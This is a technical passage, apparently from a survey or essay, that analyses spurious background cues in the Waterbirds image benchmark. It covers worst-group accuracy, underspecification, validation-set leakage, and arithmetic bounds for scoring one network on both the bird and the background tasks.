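A network can do badly on waterbirds on land because it relies on the background or because waterbirds are hard to recognise. Worst-group accuracy doesn't distinguish between these causes. To measure the second, Liu and colleagues used plain training with the backgrounds removed from both the training and the test pictures. The worst group still reached only 85.6% with the Waterbirds-95 birds and 83.0% with the Waterbirds-100 birds. Plain training on the full Waterbirds-100 pictures scored 46.4%, about 54 points below a perfect score. About 17 of those points would be missing even without backgrounds.

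They call these figures a "ceiling" reference and suggest that methods scoring above 85.6% on Waterbirds-95 may have overfitted to the benchmark. That is possible, but some of these methods could pass 85.6% just by recognising waterbirds better. The reference network learned from more than three landbirds for every waterbird, with nothing to offset the imbalance, whereas group DRO and equal sampling of the groups both give waterbirds more influence.

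Another way to separate the two causes is to compare aligned and conflict images. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) divides the test set into two halves of 2,897 images each, "Original" with the aligned images and "Flip" with the conflict images. Each half has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds, so a hard class lowers both scores by a similar amount, and the gap between them mostly reflects the effect of the background.

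Plain training scored 98.4% on Original and 76.1% on Flip, a gap of 22.3 points. The best combination of methods tested scored 94.8% and 90.6%, narrowing the gap to 4.2 points. This combination added training pictures with the bird painted out and trained the network not to give them the bird's label. It also added pictures with the background replaced by random noise, and penalised the network for sensitivity to pixels outside the bird.

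A classifier's attribution maps can match the bird's outline well even when its accuracy on Flip is low. At a high setting, that penalty produced the closest-matching maps of the methods compared, but accuracy on Flip was 72.4%, lower than with plain training.

The Flip score has less sampling error than worst-group accuracy because it pools two groups. At a score of 76%, the error is about 0.8 points. But pooling can hide poor accuracy on the smaller group, waterbirds on land. Landbirds make up 78% of Flip, so a score of 76.1% is compatible with any accuracy on waterbirds on land, from 0% to 100%. Even a score of 90.6% means only that accuracy on that group is at least about 58%.

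Original and Flip contain different birds, so some of the difference between their scores could be due to chance. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, avoided this problem by moving the same birds between backgrounds. Five plainly trained MobileNetV3-small networks, a compact type, averaged 92.0% on waterbirds on water. Accuracy was 93.2% when Mansouri pasted those birds onto other water backgrounds, so the pasting did no harm, but 40.6% when he pasted them onto land. Because the birds were identical, hard species cannot explain the drop of 52.6 points. Accuracy on landbirds taken from land fell by 26.7 points in the same test. The waterbird drop could not be predicted from the original 92.0%, so a high score on an aligned group is poor evidence that a network recognises the bird.

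### High scores that depend on the species

A good score on all four groups can still mislead because each group mixes species. "Waterbirds on land", for example, includes mallards and albatrosses, and a network may have learned to ignore the background for one but not the other. Accuracy can therefore fall below the worst-group figure if the mix of species within a group changes.

Jo and colleagues tested this with their harder version of Waterbirds-95, where the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. Seabirds also appear in training, but only in front of water.

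Three methods that use group labels had lower worst-group accuracy on the harder version of the dataset than on the ordinary one. LISA, which blends pairs of training pictures, fell from 89.2% to 79.1%. PDE, which starts with a group-balanced subset and gradually adds the rest, fell from 90.3% to 84.4%. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data reduced accuracy from 90.2% to 89.2%. These falls probably understate the effect of the harder version, because only the ordinary version contains the mislabelled species.

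Only two methods were compared with correct labels on both sides: group DRO, which lost 2.4 points, and Jo and colleagues' new method, which lost 1.4. The new method extends group DRO by shifting each picture's internal features a short distance in whatever direction raises the loss, then training on the shifted version. Smaller groups get larger shifts because a few dozen pictures are a poor guide to what else the group might contain.

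A fall of 2.4 points is not far outside the sampling error for a group of about this size, so group DRO may have generalized to the new species fairly well. Accuracy fell much more in the same kind of test on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from other colours. When the blond men wore no glasses in training but wore them in testing, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the ordinary version.

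## Why perfectly matched training data cannot say which task is meant

The harder version of Waterbirds-95 leaves some species out of one group. Waterbirds-100 leaves out two whole groups, the only ones whose pictures could show whether the labels refer to the bird or the background. A network can therefore fail the bird task through errors that its training data could not have corrected.

### The argument in four steps

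1. In the Waterbirds-100 training set, $y_i=b(x_i)=s(x_i)$ for every picture.
2. Plain training uses no other evidence, so rules that agree on those pictures have the same loss.
3. A ResNet-50 can learn a rule based on the bird or a rule based on the background, and either rule can fit the labels.
4. The training data therefore cannot favour one rule over the other. The outcome depends on the tendencies of the network and its training procedure, or on information from outside the training set.

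Reversing the task leaves these numbers unchanged, so Liu and colleagues conclude that a label means more than its number. The numbers lack a word, such as "bird" or "background", that names what to classify.

Two of the steps need qualifying. Because some landbirds are mislabelled as waterbirds, the background matches the training labels slightly better than the bird does. The third step also concerns rules that the network has finished learning. During training, the network may pick up one cue sooner, which leaves little error for the other to correct. Petryk and colleagues therefore expect that, without extra information about the task, the result will depend on which signal is easier to capture. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* gives two reasons why that might be the background: backgrounds tend to have simple features and often take up most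 of the picture.

Waterbirds-95 has 240 training images in which the bird and the background point to different labels. A rule that accurately identifies the bird type fits these images better than a rule based on the background, so a network that still relies on the background has learned poorly from the training data. Waterbirds-100 has no such images, so its training data give no reason to favour the bird rule.

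A theorem by Liu and colleagues makes this difference precise for linear regression. Two features have correlation $\rho$ in training and no correlation in testing, and only one of them generates the label. Take the simplest case, where each feature is a single number with the same variance in training and testing. If $n$ is the number of training examples, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise and $r$ the variance of the signal, the expected excess error of least squares on test data is:

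| Features used | Excess error |
|---|---|
| The right one alone | $\sigma^2/n$ |
| Both | $2\sigma^2/\bigl(n(1-\rho^2)\bigr)$ |
| The wrong one alone | $r(1+\rho^2)+\sigma^2/n$ |

With enough data, using both features is the safest policy for someone who doesn't know which is right. In the Waterbirds-95 training set, bird type and background type have a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.87. At that value, a linear regression on both features has about eight times the error of one on the right feature alone, but the error is still very small with 4,795 examples. It grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1. When $\rho$ is exactly 1, as in Waterbirds-100, least squares has no unique solution. Training a deep network on Waterbirds-100 involves the same lack of information about which feature is right.

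This problem is generally called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Its examples, from medical imaging to language processing, include predictors that perform equally well on such data but behave very differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the training data that lead to different predictions elsewhere. As that number grows, the outcome depends more on arbitrary and random factors.

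### Nothing left to reweight

Many methods for Waterbirds-95 work by giving conflict images more influence. With a weight $w_g$ for each group, they minimise something like

$$\sum_{g} w_g\,\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

In Waterbirds-100, only the two aligned groups remain in the sum. They are also the two classes, so choosing group weights is the same as choosing class weights. A method can give waterbirds more weight in training, but no choice of weights favours the bird over the background. Group DRO has the same limitation.

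In three versions of Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures, all the groups present in training are the same size. Reweighting by group size therefore changes nothing, and Liu and colleagues report identical scores for it and for plain training.

*Automated Background Swapping* reports what happened to several methods on Waterbirds when the conflict images were missing from training:

| Worst-group accuracy | With conflict images | Without |
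|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 22.0% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |

DFR retrains only the network's last layer, using data balanced across the groups. AFR also retrains the last layer but gives more weight to pictures the first round of training fitted badly. CORAL penalises differences between the features of pictures with land backgrounds and those with water backgrounds. Without conflict images, these two sets of pictures are also the two classes, so the penalty discourages features that distinguish the classes.

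The paper's explanation, that the methods' assumptions no longer hold, accounts for why they stop helping but not why all four do worse than plain training. The tuning may have contributed, since the researchers chose each method's settings with conflict images present and then reused those settings.

Group DRO also failed to help in a different kind of model, a single linear layer trained on image features from CLIP. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) reports that, after the groups that break the pattern were removed, worst-group accuracy was 43.2% with plain training and 38.9% with group DRO, with standard deviations of more than 5 points. Group DRO made little difference on versions of a celebrity-photograph dataset and an online-comment dataset that lacked such groups.

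### What plain training does on the bird task

Petryk and colleagues compared several baselines that received no guidance about where to look:

| | Worst group, Waterbirds-95 | Worst group, Waterbirds-100 | Average over groups, Waterbirds-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 73.07 ± 2.24% | 34.31 ± 7.31% | 69.83% |
| ResNet-50 with class weights | 73.66 ± 2.00% | 34.82 ± 6.65% | 70.50% |
| Attention Branch Network | 65.03 ± 2.77% | 41.56 ± 6.76% | 72.20% |
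| CLIP, zero-shot | 43.46% | 46.73% | 75.69% |
| CLIP features with logistic regression | 56.85% | 32.15% | 68.36% |

Plain training loses nearly 39 points of worst-group accuracy when the conflict images, 5% of the training set, are removed. The resulting network still scores above the 0% that a pure background classifier would get on that group, so it seems to use both cues. When they disagree, it seems to follow the background more often, at least for waterbirds on land. Other researchers' plainly trained ResNet-50s also fall between pure background and pure bird classifiers, with worst-group accuracies from 33.4% to 46.4%.

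Accuracy varies about three times as much between runs on Waterbirds-100 as on Waterbirds-95. Underspecification would predict this, because random differences between runs matter more when the training data leave open whether to use the bird or the background. This evidence is only suggestive, because accuracies near the middle of the scale have more room to vary than those near the top.

The two CLIP rows show the effect of the training set most clearly. Logistic regression trains a new classifier on the composites and leaves CLIP's image features unchanged. For the worst group, it does 13 points better than zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds-95 but almost 15 points worse on Waterbirds-100. The worst group is usually waterbirds on land, and on these images a classifier trained on thousands of perfectly matched pictures can do worse than one that wasn't trained on the dataset.

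The Attention Branch Network learns an attention map, which boosts some regions of the picture inside the network, without any outside information about which regions matter. Its 7-point advantage over plain training on Waterbirds-100 surprised Petryk and colleagues. With ten runs of each method, the difference is a little over twice its standard error, so the advantage is probably real but could be much smaller than 7 points. On Waterbirds-95, the same design does 8 points worse than plain training. It may simply have a different default bias, which happens to suit the bird task when the cues match perfectly.

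Heat maps don't support the simpler explanation that the branch network focuses on the bird more often. Petryk and colleagues checked whether the highest point of each network's map fell inside the bird's outline. On Waterbirds-100, it did for 46% of pictures with plain training but only 26% with the branch network. Class weighting also gave 26%, though its accuracy was almost the same as plain training's. These maps therefore poorly predict which network will do better on conflict images.

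### Gains without conflict images

Liu and colleagues also trained a range of earlier methods on both datasets, and most beat plain training on Waterbirds-100. If the four-step argument is right, nothing in the training data could have indicated to these methods that the task was about birds.

| Method | What it emphasises | Worst group, Waterbirds-95 | Worst group, Waterbirds-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
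| Plain training | Nothing in particular | 64.9% | 46.4 ± 6.9% |
| CVaR DRO | The fraction of pictures with the highest loss | 73.1% | 58.0 ± 2.2% |
| LfF | Pictures that a deliberately biased network gets wrong | 79.1% | 61.5 ± 2.8% |
| JTT | Pictures that a first round of training gets wrong | 86.4% | 61.3 ± 5.5% |
| CnC | Similar features for pictures of the same class that a first network treats differently | 86.5% | 62.1 ± 0.9% |
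| Group reweighting | Small groups | 89.3% | 56.4 ± 2.3% |
| IRM | Rules that work equally well across several training environments | 76.2% | 57.0 ± 5.4% |
| DFR | Balanced data for the last layer | 89.7% | 48.2 ± 0.4% |

CVaR DRO, LfF, JTT (the method from *Just Train Twice*) and CnC don't need group labels. They look for pictures that are difficult for a network, which in Waterbirds-95 include many of the conflict images. Waterbirds-100 has no conflict images, so its difficult pictures must be aligned ones. Some of these probably have a clearly visible bird but an ambiguous background, such as a lake almost hidden by trees. Giving them more weight would favour the bird, which could explain part of the gain. The effect depends on the photographs, though, and in a set with clear scenery and blurred birds, the same methods would favour the background.

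Group reweighting can't work like that. It amounts to class weighting here, and Liu and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points, while class weighting in Petryk and colleagues' experiments raised it by half a point. The class imbalance is the same in both, so balancing the classes can't fully explain the larger gain. Differences in training length, learning rate or the choice of the final network must account for some of it.

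Even the best of these methods, at 62.1%, remains far below the 83.0% that plain training reaches with the backgrounds removed.

### Validation pictures can supply the missing information

If a researcher tested the two hypothetical classifiers described earlier on a balanced validation set, the one using only the bird would have higher average accuracy than the one using only the background. The researcher would therefore keep the bird classifier, and the validation labels would have supplied the information missing from training. This comparison doesn't require group labels.

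Choosing a network this way is common. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), like earlier work on Waterbirds, keeps the network with the highest worst-group accuracy on the balanced validation set. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) points out that any method tuned on that set has access to information about the test distribution and should therefore score higher.

The main experiments on perfectly matched data differ in how much information could have leaked in this way.

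Half of the images in Liu and colleagues' validation set for Waterbirds-100 are conflict images. They stopped training their own method when worst-group accuracy on this set peaked, which they describe as a way to compare fairly with previous work. For the other methods, they searched over three learning rates and two strengths of penalty on large parameters. If they chose among these settings by the same measure, every score in their table depends partly on information about which task is meant.

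Petryk and colleagues' validation set has the same mix, but it could influence their results on the bird task only indirectly, because they reused their Waterbirds-95 settings for that task. On the background task, their guided method used a guidance penalty of 1,000 instead of 10,000. If they chose the smaller value using the relabelled validation pictures, the guided score on that task benefited from those pictures as well as from the guiding phrase.

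*Automated Background Swapping* used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training most of its methods, but does not specify whether the validation set still had conflict images when the training set had none. One of its results suggests that the validation set did not resemble the test set. Adding heavy distortions to the training images lowered the average test accuracy of plain training from 68.4% to 61.5%, while validation accuracy stayed about the same. If half the validation images had been conflict images, validation accuracy should have dropped by a similar amount.

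Păduraru and colleagues chose their models by validation accuracy averaged over the two classes. They describe removing the minority groups from the datasets, which could include the validation sets.

Choosing which run to keep by its validation accuracy can have a large effect on its own. In Petryk and colleagues' experiments, plain training gave worst-group accuracies with a mean of 34% and a standard deviation of 7 points. If such accuracies are roughly normally distributed, keeping whichever of ten runs has the best worst-group accuracy on the balanced validation set would raise the expected test score by about 10 points. This estimate allows for the noise from validating on only 133 waterbirds on land.

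The gain that Liu and colleagues report for group reweighting is also ten points. Selection may not explain it, because plain training seems to have gone through the same search. Selection would explain the gain only if reweighting produced a wider range of networks to choose from, or if the search happened to suit reweighting better. Group DRO gained nothing in the two experiments that did not choose the final model by worst-group accuracy, which fits the selection explanation, but those experiments also differ in many other ways.

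Removing the conflict images from the validation set would stop this leak, but it would not make the selection neutral. On aligned images alone, the hypothetical background classifier scores 100% and the bird classifier 90%, so the researcher would keep the background classifier even when the task is to identify the bird. Fixing the training length and choosing the settings before anyone looks at a conflict image would avoid both problems.

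### Does the test demand the impossible?

A critic could reasonably call the bird task on Waterbirds-100 unfair, because the researcher marks the network wrong for using the background. The network receives 4,795 training pictures, each labeled 0 or 1, and nothing indicates that the bird matters more than the background.

This criticism is correct for methods that use only the pictures and the numbers. Such a method receives the same input for both tasks, so it cannot adapt to the intended one. Its score on the bird task should not count as a measure of how well it learns from evidence. A gain from 46% to 61% without outside information may only mean that the method's default preference has moved towards the bird, not that the method has become more robust. That change would be a disadvantage if the task were to classify backgrounds.

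The default preference is still worth measuring, because people train classifiers on data like this. *Automated Background Swapping* notes that pictures that break a pattern can be too expensive or physically difficult to collect. Păduraru and colleagues add that perfect correlations can arise from how someone gathers a dataset. In such cases, users get the classifier's default behaviour, whether or not it suits the task.

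The test can also measure the value of outside information. Petryk and colleagues argue that people who build a classifier normally know what its categories mean, even though training reduces them to numbers. Guiding the network with the phrase "a photo of a bird" raised worst-group accuracy from 34.3% to 56.7%. On Waterbirds-95, a similar gain could come from making better use of the 240 conflict images. Waterbirds-100 has no such images, so the gain is easier to credit to the phrase, as long as no other information about the task was used.

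Information about which task is meant is easy to overlook. Păduraru and colleagues start their linear layer from CLIP's numerical representations of the class names, so even their plain training includes information about birds from the start. They also use a language model to remove bird-related words from a list of concepts found in the training pictures. They then select some of the remaining concepts, such as "forest" and "lake", and add a penalty that discourages the classifier from using them to favour either class. Worst-group accuracy rose to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when they picked from the remaining concepts at random. Although the concepts come from the training pictures, someone must already know the task to decide to remove "bird" and keep "forest". For the background task, the same procedure would have to remove "forest" and keep "bird".

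A training method can also delay the choice between bird and background. *Automated Background Swapping* cites work that trains several networks together and requires them to differ. If one learned to use the bird and another the background, a few labelled conflict images would be enough to choose between them.

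## One network marked with two answer keys: what the gap measures

Because the Waterbirds-100 training labels are the same for both tasks, a researcher can record the answers of one network trained in the standard way to the 5,794 test pictures and mark them twice, once against the bird labels and once against the background labels. The background score is usually several points higher. The gap depends only on how often the answers match the bird label and how often they match the background label in pictures where the two labels disagree. It doesn't show that the network does better when asked about backgrounds, because its answers are the same both times.

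The derivation below follows from the definitions of the two tasks. It does not come from any of the papers whose scores it uses.

### From two scores to one preference

An answer to an aligned image is right on both tasks or wrong on both. A conflict image has opposite labels on the two tasks, so every answer is right on one and wrong on the other. If the network outputs 1 for the puffin in the bamboo forest, it has classified the bird correctly and the background incorrectly.

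Let $A$ be the network's accuracy on aligned images, which is the same for both tasks, and let $C$ be its bird-task accuracy on conflict images. Its background-task accuracy on conflict images must then be $1-C$. The test set has 2,897 pictures of each kind, so the overall accuracies are

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{bird}}=\frac{A+C}{2},\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{background}}=\frac{A+(1-C)}{2}.$$

Subtracting one from the other, and then adding them, gives

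$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{background}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{bird}}=\tfrac12-C,\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{background}}+\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{bird}}=A+\tfrac12.$$

Accuracy on aligned images cancels out of the difference between the two overall scores, and the preference between cues cancels out of their sum, so the two scores are enough to recover both $A$ and $C$.

The gap ranges from +50 points, when every answer on a conflict image matches the background, to −50 points, when every answer matches the bird. The gap is zero when the answers match each cue equally often. A network that guessed at random would also have a gap of zero, but its two scores would add up to only about 100%, because $A$ would be about 50%.

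Of the two hypothetical classifiers from earlier, the one that uses only the background scores 50% against the bird labels and 100% against the background labels, a gap of +50. The one that uses only the bird scores 90% and 50%, a gap of −40. The gap would be −50 if it identified every bird correctly, but it gets a tenth of them wrong, and on a conflict image the wrong bird label is always the right background label.

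Only the 2,897 conflict images contribute sampling error to the gap, because aligned images cancel out. At $C=40\%$, the standard error is about 0.9 points, roughly half that of an accuracy measured on the 642 waterbirds on land.

### Three kinds of plainly trained network

Rao and colleagues published the accuracy for each of the four groups on both tasks, for networks trained without guidance. They used an ordinary ResNet-50, a B-cos ResNet-50 and an X-DNN ResNet-50. The X-DNN variant makes it possible to compute one common type of attribution map exactly with little computation. Each accuracy is the average of two training runs.

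| Network | Task | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | Bird | 99.4% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 96.5% | 68.7% |
| B-cos | Background | 99.4% | 62.8% | 56.6% | 96.5% | 80.1% |
| X-DNN | Bird | 99.3% | 39.8% | 38.6% | 96.3% | 69.1% |
| X-DNN | Background | 99.3% | 60.2% | 61.4% | 96.3% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary | Bird | 99.4% | 39.6% | 53.7% | 97.7% | 70.8% |
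| Ordinary | Background | 99.4% | 60.4% | 46.3% | 97.7% | 78.1% |

For each network, the two accuracies on an aligned group are identical, and the two accuracies on a conflict group add up to exactly 100%. The spreads between runs also match. For the B-cos networks tested on waterbirds on land, the spread is 2.4 points on both tasks, as expected, because subtracting a set of numbers from 100 doesn't change how far apart they are. These must be the same networks marked twice, or retrained copies that came out identical.

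The validation set helps explain why. Rao and colleagues trained for 350 passes through the data and kept the version of the network with the highest validation accuracy. Their validation set has no conflict images, so its labels are the same on both tasks, and they would keep the same version for either one.

The gap formula gives the following values of $C$:

| Network | Background score minus bird score | Conflict images answered with the bird's label ($C$) | Conflict images answered with the background's label |
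|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 80.1 − 68.7 = 11.4 points | 38.6% | 61.4% |
| X-DNN | 79.6 − 69.1 = 10.5 points | 39.5% | 60.5% |
| Ordinary | 78.1 − 70.8 = 7.3 points | 42.7% | 57.3% |

The group accuracies provide a check. For the B-cos networks, weighting the two conflict groups by their size gives

$$C=\frac{2255\times 37.2\%+642\times 43.4\%}{2897}=38.6\%.$$

The same calculation gives 39.5% for the X-DNNs and 42.7% for the ordinary networks, so all three agree with the gap formula. The two B-cos scores add up to 148.8%, which implies an accuracy of 98.8% on aligned images. The group figures also give 98.8%.

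All three kinds of network use the background more than the bird, but not by much. A B-cos network gives the background's label to about 1,779 of the 2,897 conflict images and the bird's label to the other 1,118. A classifier that used only the background would have a gap of 50 points, more than four times the B-cos network's gap.

The identity holds for whatever labels the dataset records, so the three mislabelled species don't affect it, but they do make its meaning slightly less exact. The dataset labels about 43 pictures of landbirds on land as waterbirds. For those pictures, the answer "land" counts as matching only the background when it matches both the bird and the background. They make up about 1.5% of the conflict images.

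### What the gap leaves open

The gap measures a preference in the network's final answers. It is not evidence that the network never learned to recognise birds. Suppose a network gives the background a weight of 0.51 and the bird a weight of 0.49, and answers 1 whenever the weighted total exceeds one half:

$$0.51\,s(x)+0.49\,b(x)>0.5.$$

A landbird on water scores 0.51, so the network outputs 1, while a waterbird on land scores 0.49, so it outputs 0. The network therefore gives every conflict image the background's label, and the gap is 50 points, the same as for a network with no information about birds. A small difference in weight between two well-learned cues can thus produce the largest possible gap.

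Real networks can hold this kind of unused information. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports that a network given standard training on Waterbirds-100 had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on the composite images but 94% on the same kind of birds against a plain grey background.

A network can also give the answer that matches the background without using the background. The hypothetical bird classifier does this on 10% of conflict images because it gets the bird wrong. Some of the 61.4% for the B-cos networks could also come from misidentified birds. Accuracy close to 99% on aligned images doesn't rule this out, because there the background can make up for a bird that is hard to identify. Even without backgrounds, Liu and colleagues' plainly trained networks misclassified 17% of the worst group.

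### When the "worst group" is fixed in advance

In their main results, Rao and colleagues report overall accuracy and a "worst" accuracy, which they define as accuracy on waterbirds on land. They use that group for both tasks, even where another group scored lower. For the B-cos networks on the bird task, they report a "worst" accuracy of 43.4%, but accuracy on landbirds on water was 37.2%.

| Network | Bird task: waterbirds on land | Bird task: lowest group | Background task: waterbirds on land | Background task: lowest group |
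|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 43.4% | 37.2% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| X-DNN | 38.6% | 38.6% | 61.4% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary | 53.7% | 39.6% | 46.3% | 46.3% |

The choice of groups to compare matters most for the ordinary network. On images of waterbirds on land, it scores 53.7% for birds and 46.3% for backgrounds, an apparent 7.4-point preference for the bird. Comparing the same network's lowest-scoring group on each task gives 39.6% for birds and 46.3% for backgrounds, a 6.7-point preference for the background. The overall accuracies also suggest a preference for the background.

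To see where the reversal comes from, let $c_1$ be bird-task accuracy on landbirds on water and $c_2$ bird-task accuracy on waterbirds on land. The fixed group gives a gap of

$$(1-c_2)-c_2=1-2c_2,$$

which ignores landbirds on water altogether. If the lowest group on each task is a conflict group, as it is for all three networks here, the gap between the two true worst-group accuracies is

$$\bigl(1-\max(c_1,c_2)\bigr)-\min(c_1,c_2)=1-c_1-c_2,$$

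which treats the two conflict groups equally.

The groups can differ because a network may favour one label as well as one cue. This is easier to see from how often each network answers 1, meaning "waterbird" or "water":

| Network | Landbirds on water: answers 1 | Waterbirds on land: answers 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure background classifier | 100% | 0% |
| Pure bird classifier | 0% | 100% |
| B-cos | 62.8% | 43.4% |
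| X-DNN | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| Ordinary | 60.4% | 53.7% |

The difference between the columns measures the network's preference for the background, and their average shows whether it favours one label. For the ordinary network the difference is only 6.7 points but the average is 57%, so it tends to answer "water" whenever either the bird or the background suggests it. This raises its bird-task score on waterbirds on land and lowers it on landbirds on water. The X-DNN average is 49%, so that network hardly favours either label and its bird-task score is about the same on both groups.

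The lean towards "water" is surprising, because the class imbalance should push a network towards "land". Perhaps open water and seabirds are each distinctive enough for either one alone to make a network answer "water", though accuracy scores can't confirm this. The size of the lean is uncertain, because each average comes from only two runs. For waterbirds on land, the ordinary network's spread of 2.1 points means that its two runs were about 3 to 4 points apart.

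Fixing the group in advance is defensible. Waterbirds on land are usually the worst group, as Petryk and colleagues note, and a fixed group avoids the slight downward bias of taking a minimum. But a reader who sees "worst" will assume that no group did worse. One of the guided B-cos results, for instance, is listed as a "worst" accuracy of 56.1%, although accuracy on landbirds on water was 40.4%.

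A fixed group also makes the second score redundant for an unguided network. If the bird-task score is 43.4%, the background-task score must be 56.6%, because the two add up to 100%.

### Two limits on a single network

The same arithmetic limits how well one network can do on both tasks. Its worst-group accuracy on the bird task is at most $c_1$, because landbirds on water are one of the four groups. On the background task it is at most $1-c_1$, for the same reason. Therefore

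$$\mathrm{WGA}_{\text{bird}}+\mathrm{WGA}_{\text{background}}\le c_1+(1-c_1)=100\%.$$

When the conflict groups have the lowest accuracy on both tasks, the sum equals $100\%-|c_1-c_2|$, so its shortfall from 100% measures how much the network favours one label. The networks Rao and colleagues trained have sums of 93.8% for B-cos, 98.8% for X-DNN and 85.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Therefore, no single network can exceed 50% worst-group accuracy on both tasks. If a paper reports 60% on birds and 70% on backgrounds, those scores come from two different networks, and something in the training or selection must have made the networks differ.

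The second limit applies to overall accuracy. The two overall scores add up to $A+50\%$, and $A$ cannot exceed 100%, so the sum cannot exceed 150%.

This second limit depends on how a paper calculates its average. Suppose conflict images have a total weight of $w$ in the average and aligned images have the rest. With $A$ and $C$ weighted in the same way, the gap and the limit become

$$\text{gap}=w(1-2C),\qquad \text{sum}\le 2-w.$$

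Counting every test picture equally and counting every group equally both give $w=\tfrac12$, so the limit is 150% in both cases. $C$ can still differ, because landbirds on water make up 78% of the conflict images but only one of the two conflict groups. For the ordinary network, the gap is 7.3 points when pictures count equally and 3.4 points when groups do.

Weighting the groups by their training shares, as Sagawa and colleagues and *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* do, nearly eliminates the gap. In Waterbirds-95 this makes $w$ about 5%, so even a pure background classifier would have a gap of only 5 points, and the B-cos gap of 11.4 points would shrink to about 1. With the Waterbirds-100 training shares, $w$ is zero, so the two averages are always equal.

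Both limits hold for averages over several runs if the same runs are marked on both tasks. They also hold in expectation if a researcher trains separate networks for each task by the same procedure, because both sets are random samples from the same distribution. With few such runs, the sums could still exceed the limits by chance.

### Baselines that break the limits

The plain-training scores from three other papers can be checked in the same way:

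| Plain training on Waterbirds-100 | Worst group: bird + background | Average: bird + background |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for one network | 100% | 150% |
| Petryk and colleagues | 34.31 + 72.90 = 107.2% | 69.83 + 86.75 = 156.6% |
| *Invariance Pair Guidance* | 37.9 + 62.7 = 100.6% | 69.3 + 83.3 = 152.6% |
| *Last Layer Re-Training* | 38.4 + 36.1 = 74.5% | not compared |

The two baselines of Petryk and colleagues break both limits, so they can't come from the same networks. If they did, accuracy on aligned images would have to be 106.6%.

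The averages, which count the four groups equally, also show that the two sets of networks differ by at least 13 points in how often they give conflict images the background's label. The bird-task networks averaged 69.83%, so even if they were right on every aligned image, they gave the background's label to at most 60.3% of conflict images, counting both conflict groups equally. By the same reasoning, the background-task networks did so for at least 73.5%. The background-task networks are the unusual set, since the bird-task networks resemble those of Rao and colleagues, whose figures, counted the same way, run from 53% to 61%.

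Chance is unlikely to explain why the averages sum to more than the limit. Over ten runs, the bird-task average had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so the standard error of its mean is about 0.6 points. Petryk and colleagues give no spread for the background baseline. Even if it came from a single run with the same variability, the sum would be about three standard deviations above the limit. The worst-group sum is weaker evidence because worst-group accuracy on the bird task varied by 7.3 points between runs, about as much as that sum exceeds the limit.

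The plain baselines for both tasks used the same training pictures, learning rates, batch size and number of passes through the data (200), so different training settings are not the explanation either. The labels on the validation and test pictures did change. But changing the test labels alone would only mark the same answers against a different key, so both limits would still apply.

The most likely cause is therefore selection on the relabelled validation pictures, though this is an inference. Petryk and colleagues say they chose their settings by validation accuracy, but they don't say how they chose which version of a network to keep from each run. If they kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, they would have chosen different versions for the two tasks. Half of the validation pictures are conflict images, and accuracy on the aligned half probably changes little late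 in training. The version that scores best on birds is then close to the one that scores worst on backgrounds, so the two tasks would select versions from opposite ends of the same run.

This could account for the whole excess only if a network's preference drifted by at least 13 points during training. That is plausible, since the training loss doesn't constrain the answers to conflict images, but the paper doesn't track the drift.

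If the inference is right, the validation labels would have supplied some information about the task, so 72.90% is not what plain training achieves without any. The background-task networks would also do badly on birds. Because they average 72.90% on the worst background-task group, their worst-group accuracy on the bird task could be at most 27.1%, about 7 points below the published bird baseline of 34.31%. Comparing 34.31% with 72.90% therefore exaggerates how much more any one network relies on the background than on the bird.

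*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) is a paper on training with pairs of pictures that differ only in the misleading cue. The two averages for its baseline add up to 152.6%, a smaller excess. With ten runs for each task, the standard error of that sum is about 0.7 points, so chance is again an unlikely explanation. The two sets of networks must differ by at least 5 points in how often they follow the background. The worst-group sum of 100.6% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it is not a clear violation. It is still higher than one would expect from a single set of networks, which could reach 100% only if accuracy was the same on both conflict groups in every run.

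The case for selection is stronger here because Surner and colleagues state that they chose the models with the highest worst-group accuracy on the official validation set, which is balanced. On the background task, that accuracy would depend on the background labels. Different training settings for the two tasks could have had a similar effect.

Their results table also contains a mistake that affects the background baselines. For the reversed task, it lists the plain baseline's scores, 86.8% and 72.9%, as those of Petryk and colleagues' language-guided method.

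The sum for *Last Layer Re-Training* is well within the limit, so its two scores could come from one network. If they did, the network's accuracy on the two conflict groups would differ by 25.5 points. With the groups counted equally, its answers would match the bird 51% of the time, showing almost no preference between the cues. The low scores on both tasks would then come mainly from a bias towards one label. A network that recognises both birds and backgrounds can still have worst-group accuracies below 40% on both tasks.

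## Using a cue and having learned it are different things

If a network gets only 38% of its worst group right on the bird task, that is some evidence that it uses the background. It is much weaker evidence that the network never learned to recognise the birds, or that neural networks in general favour backgrounds.

### Taking the scenery away

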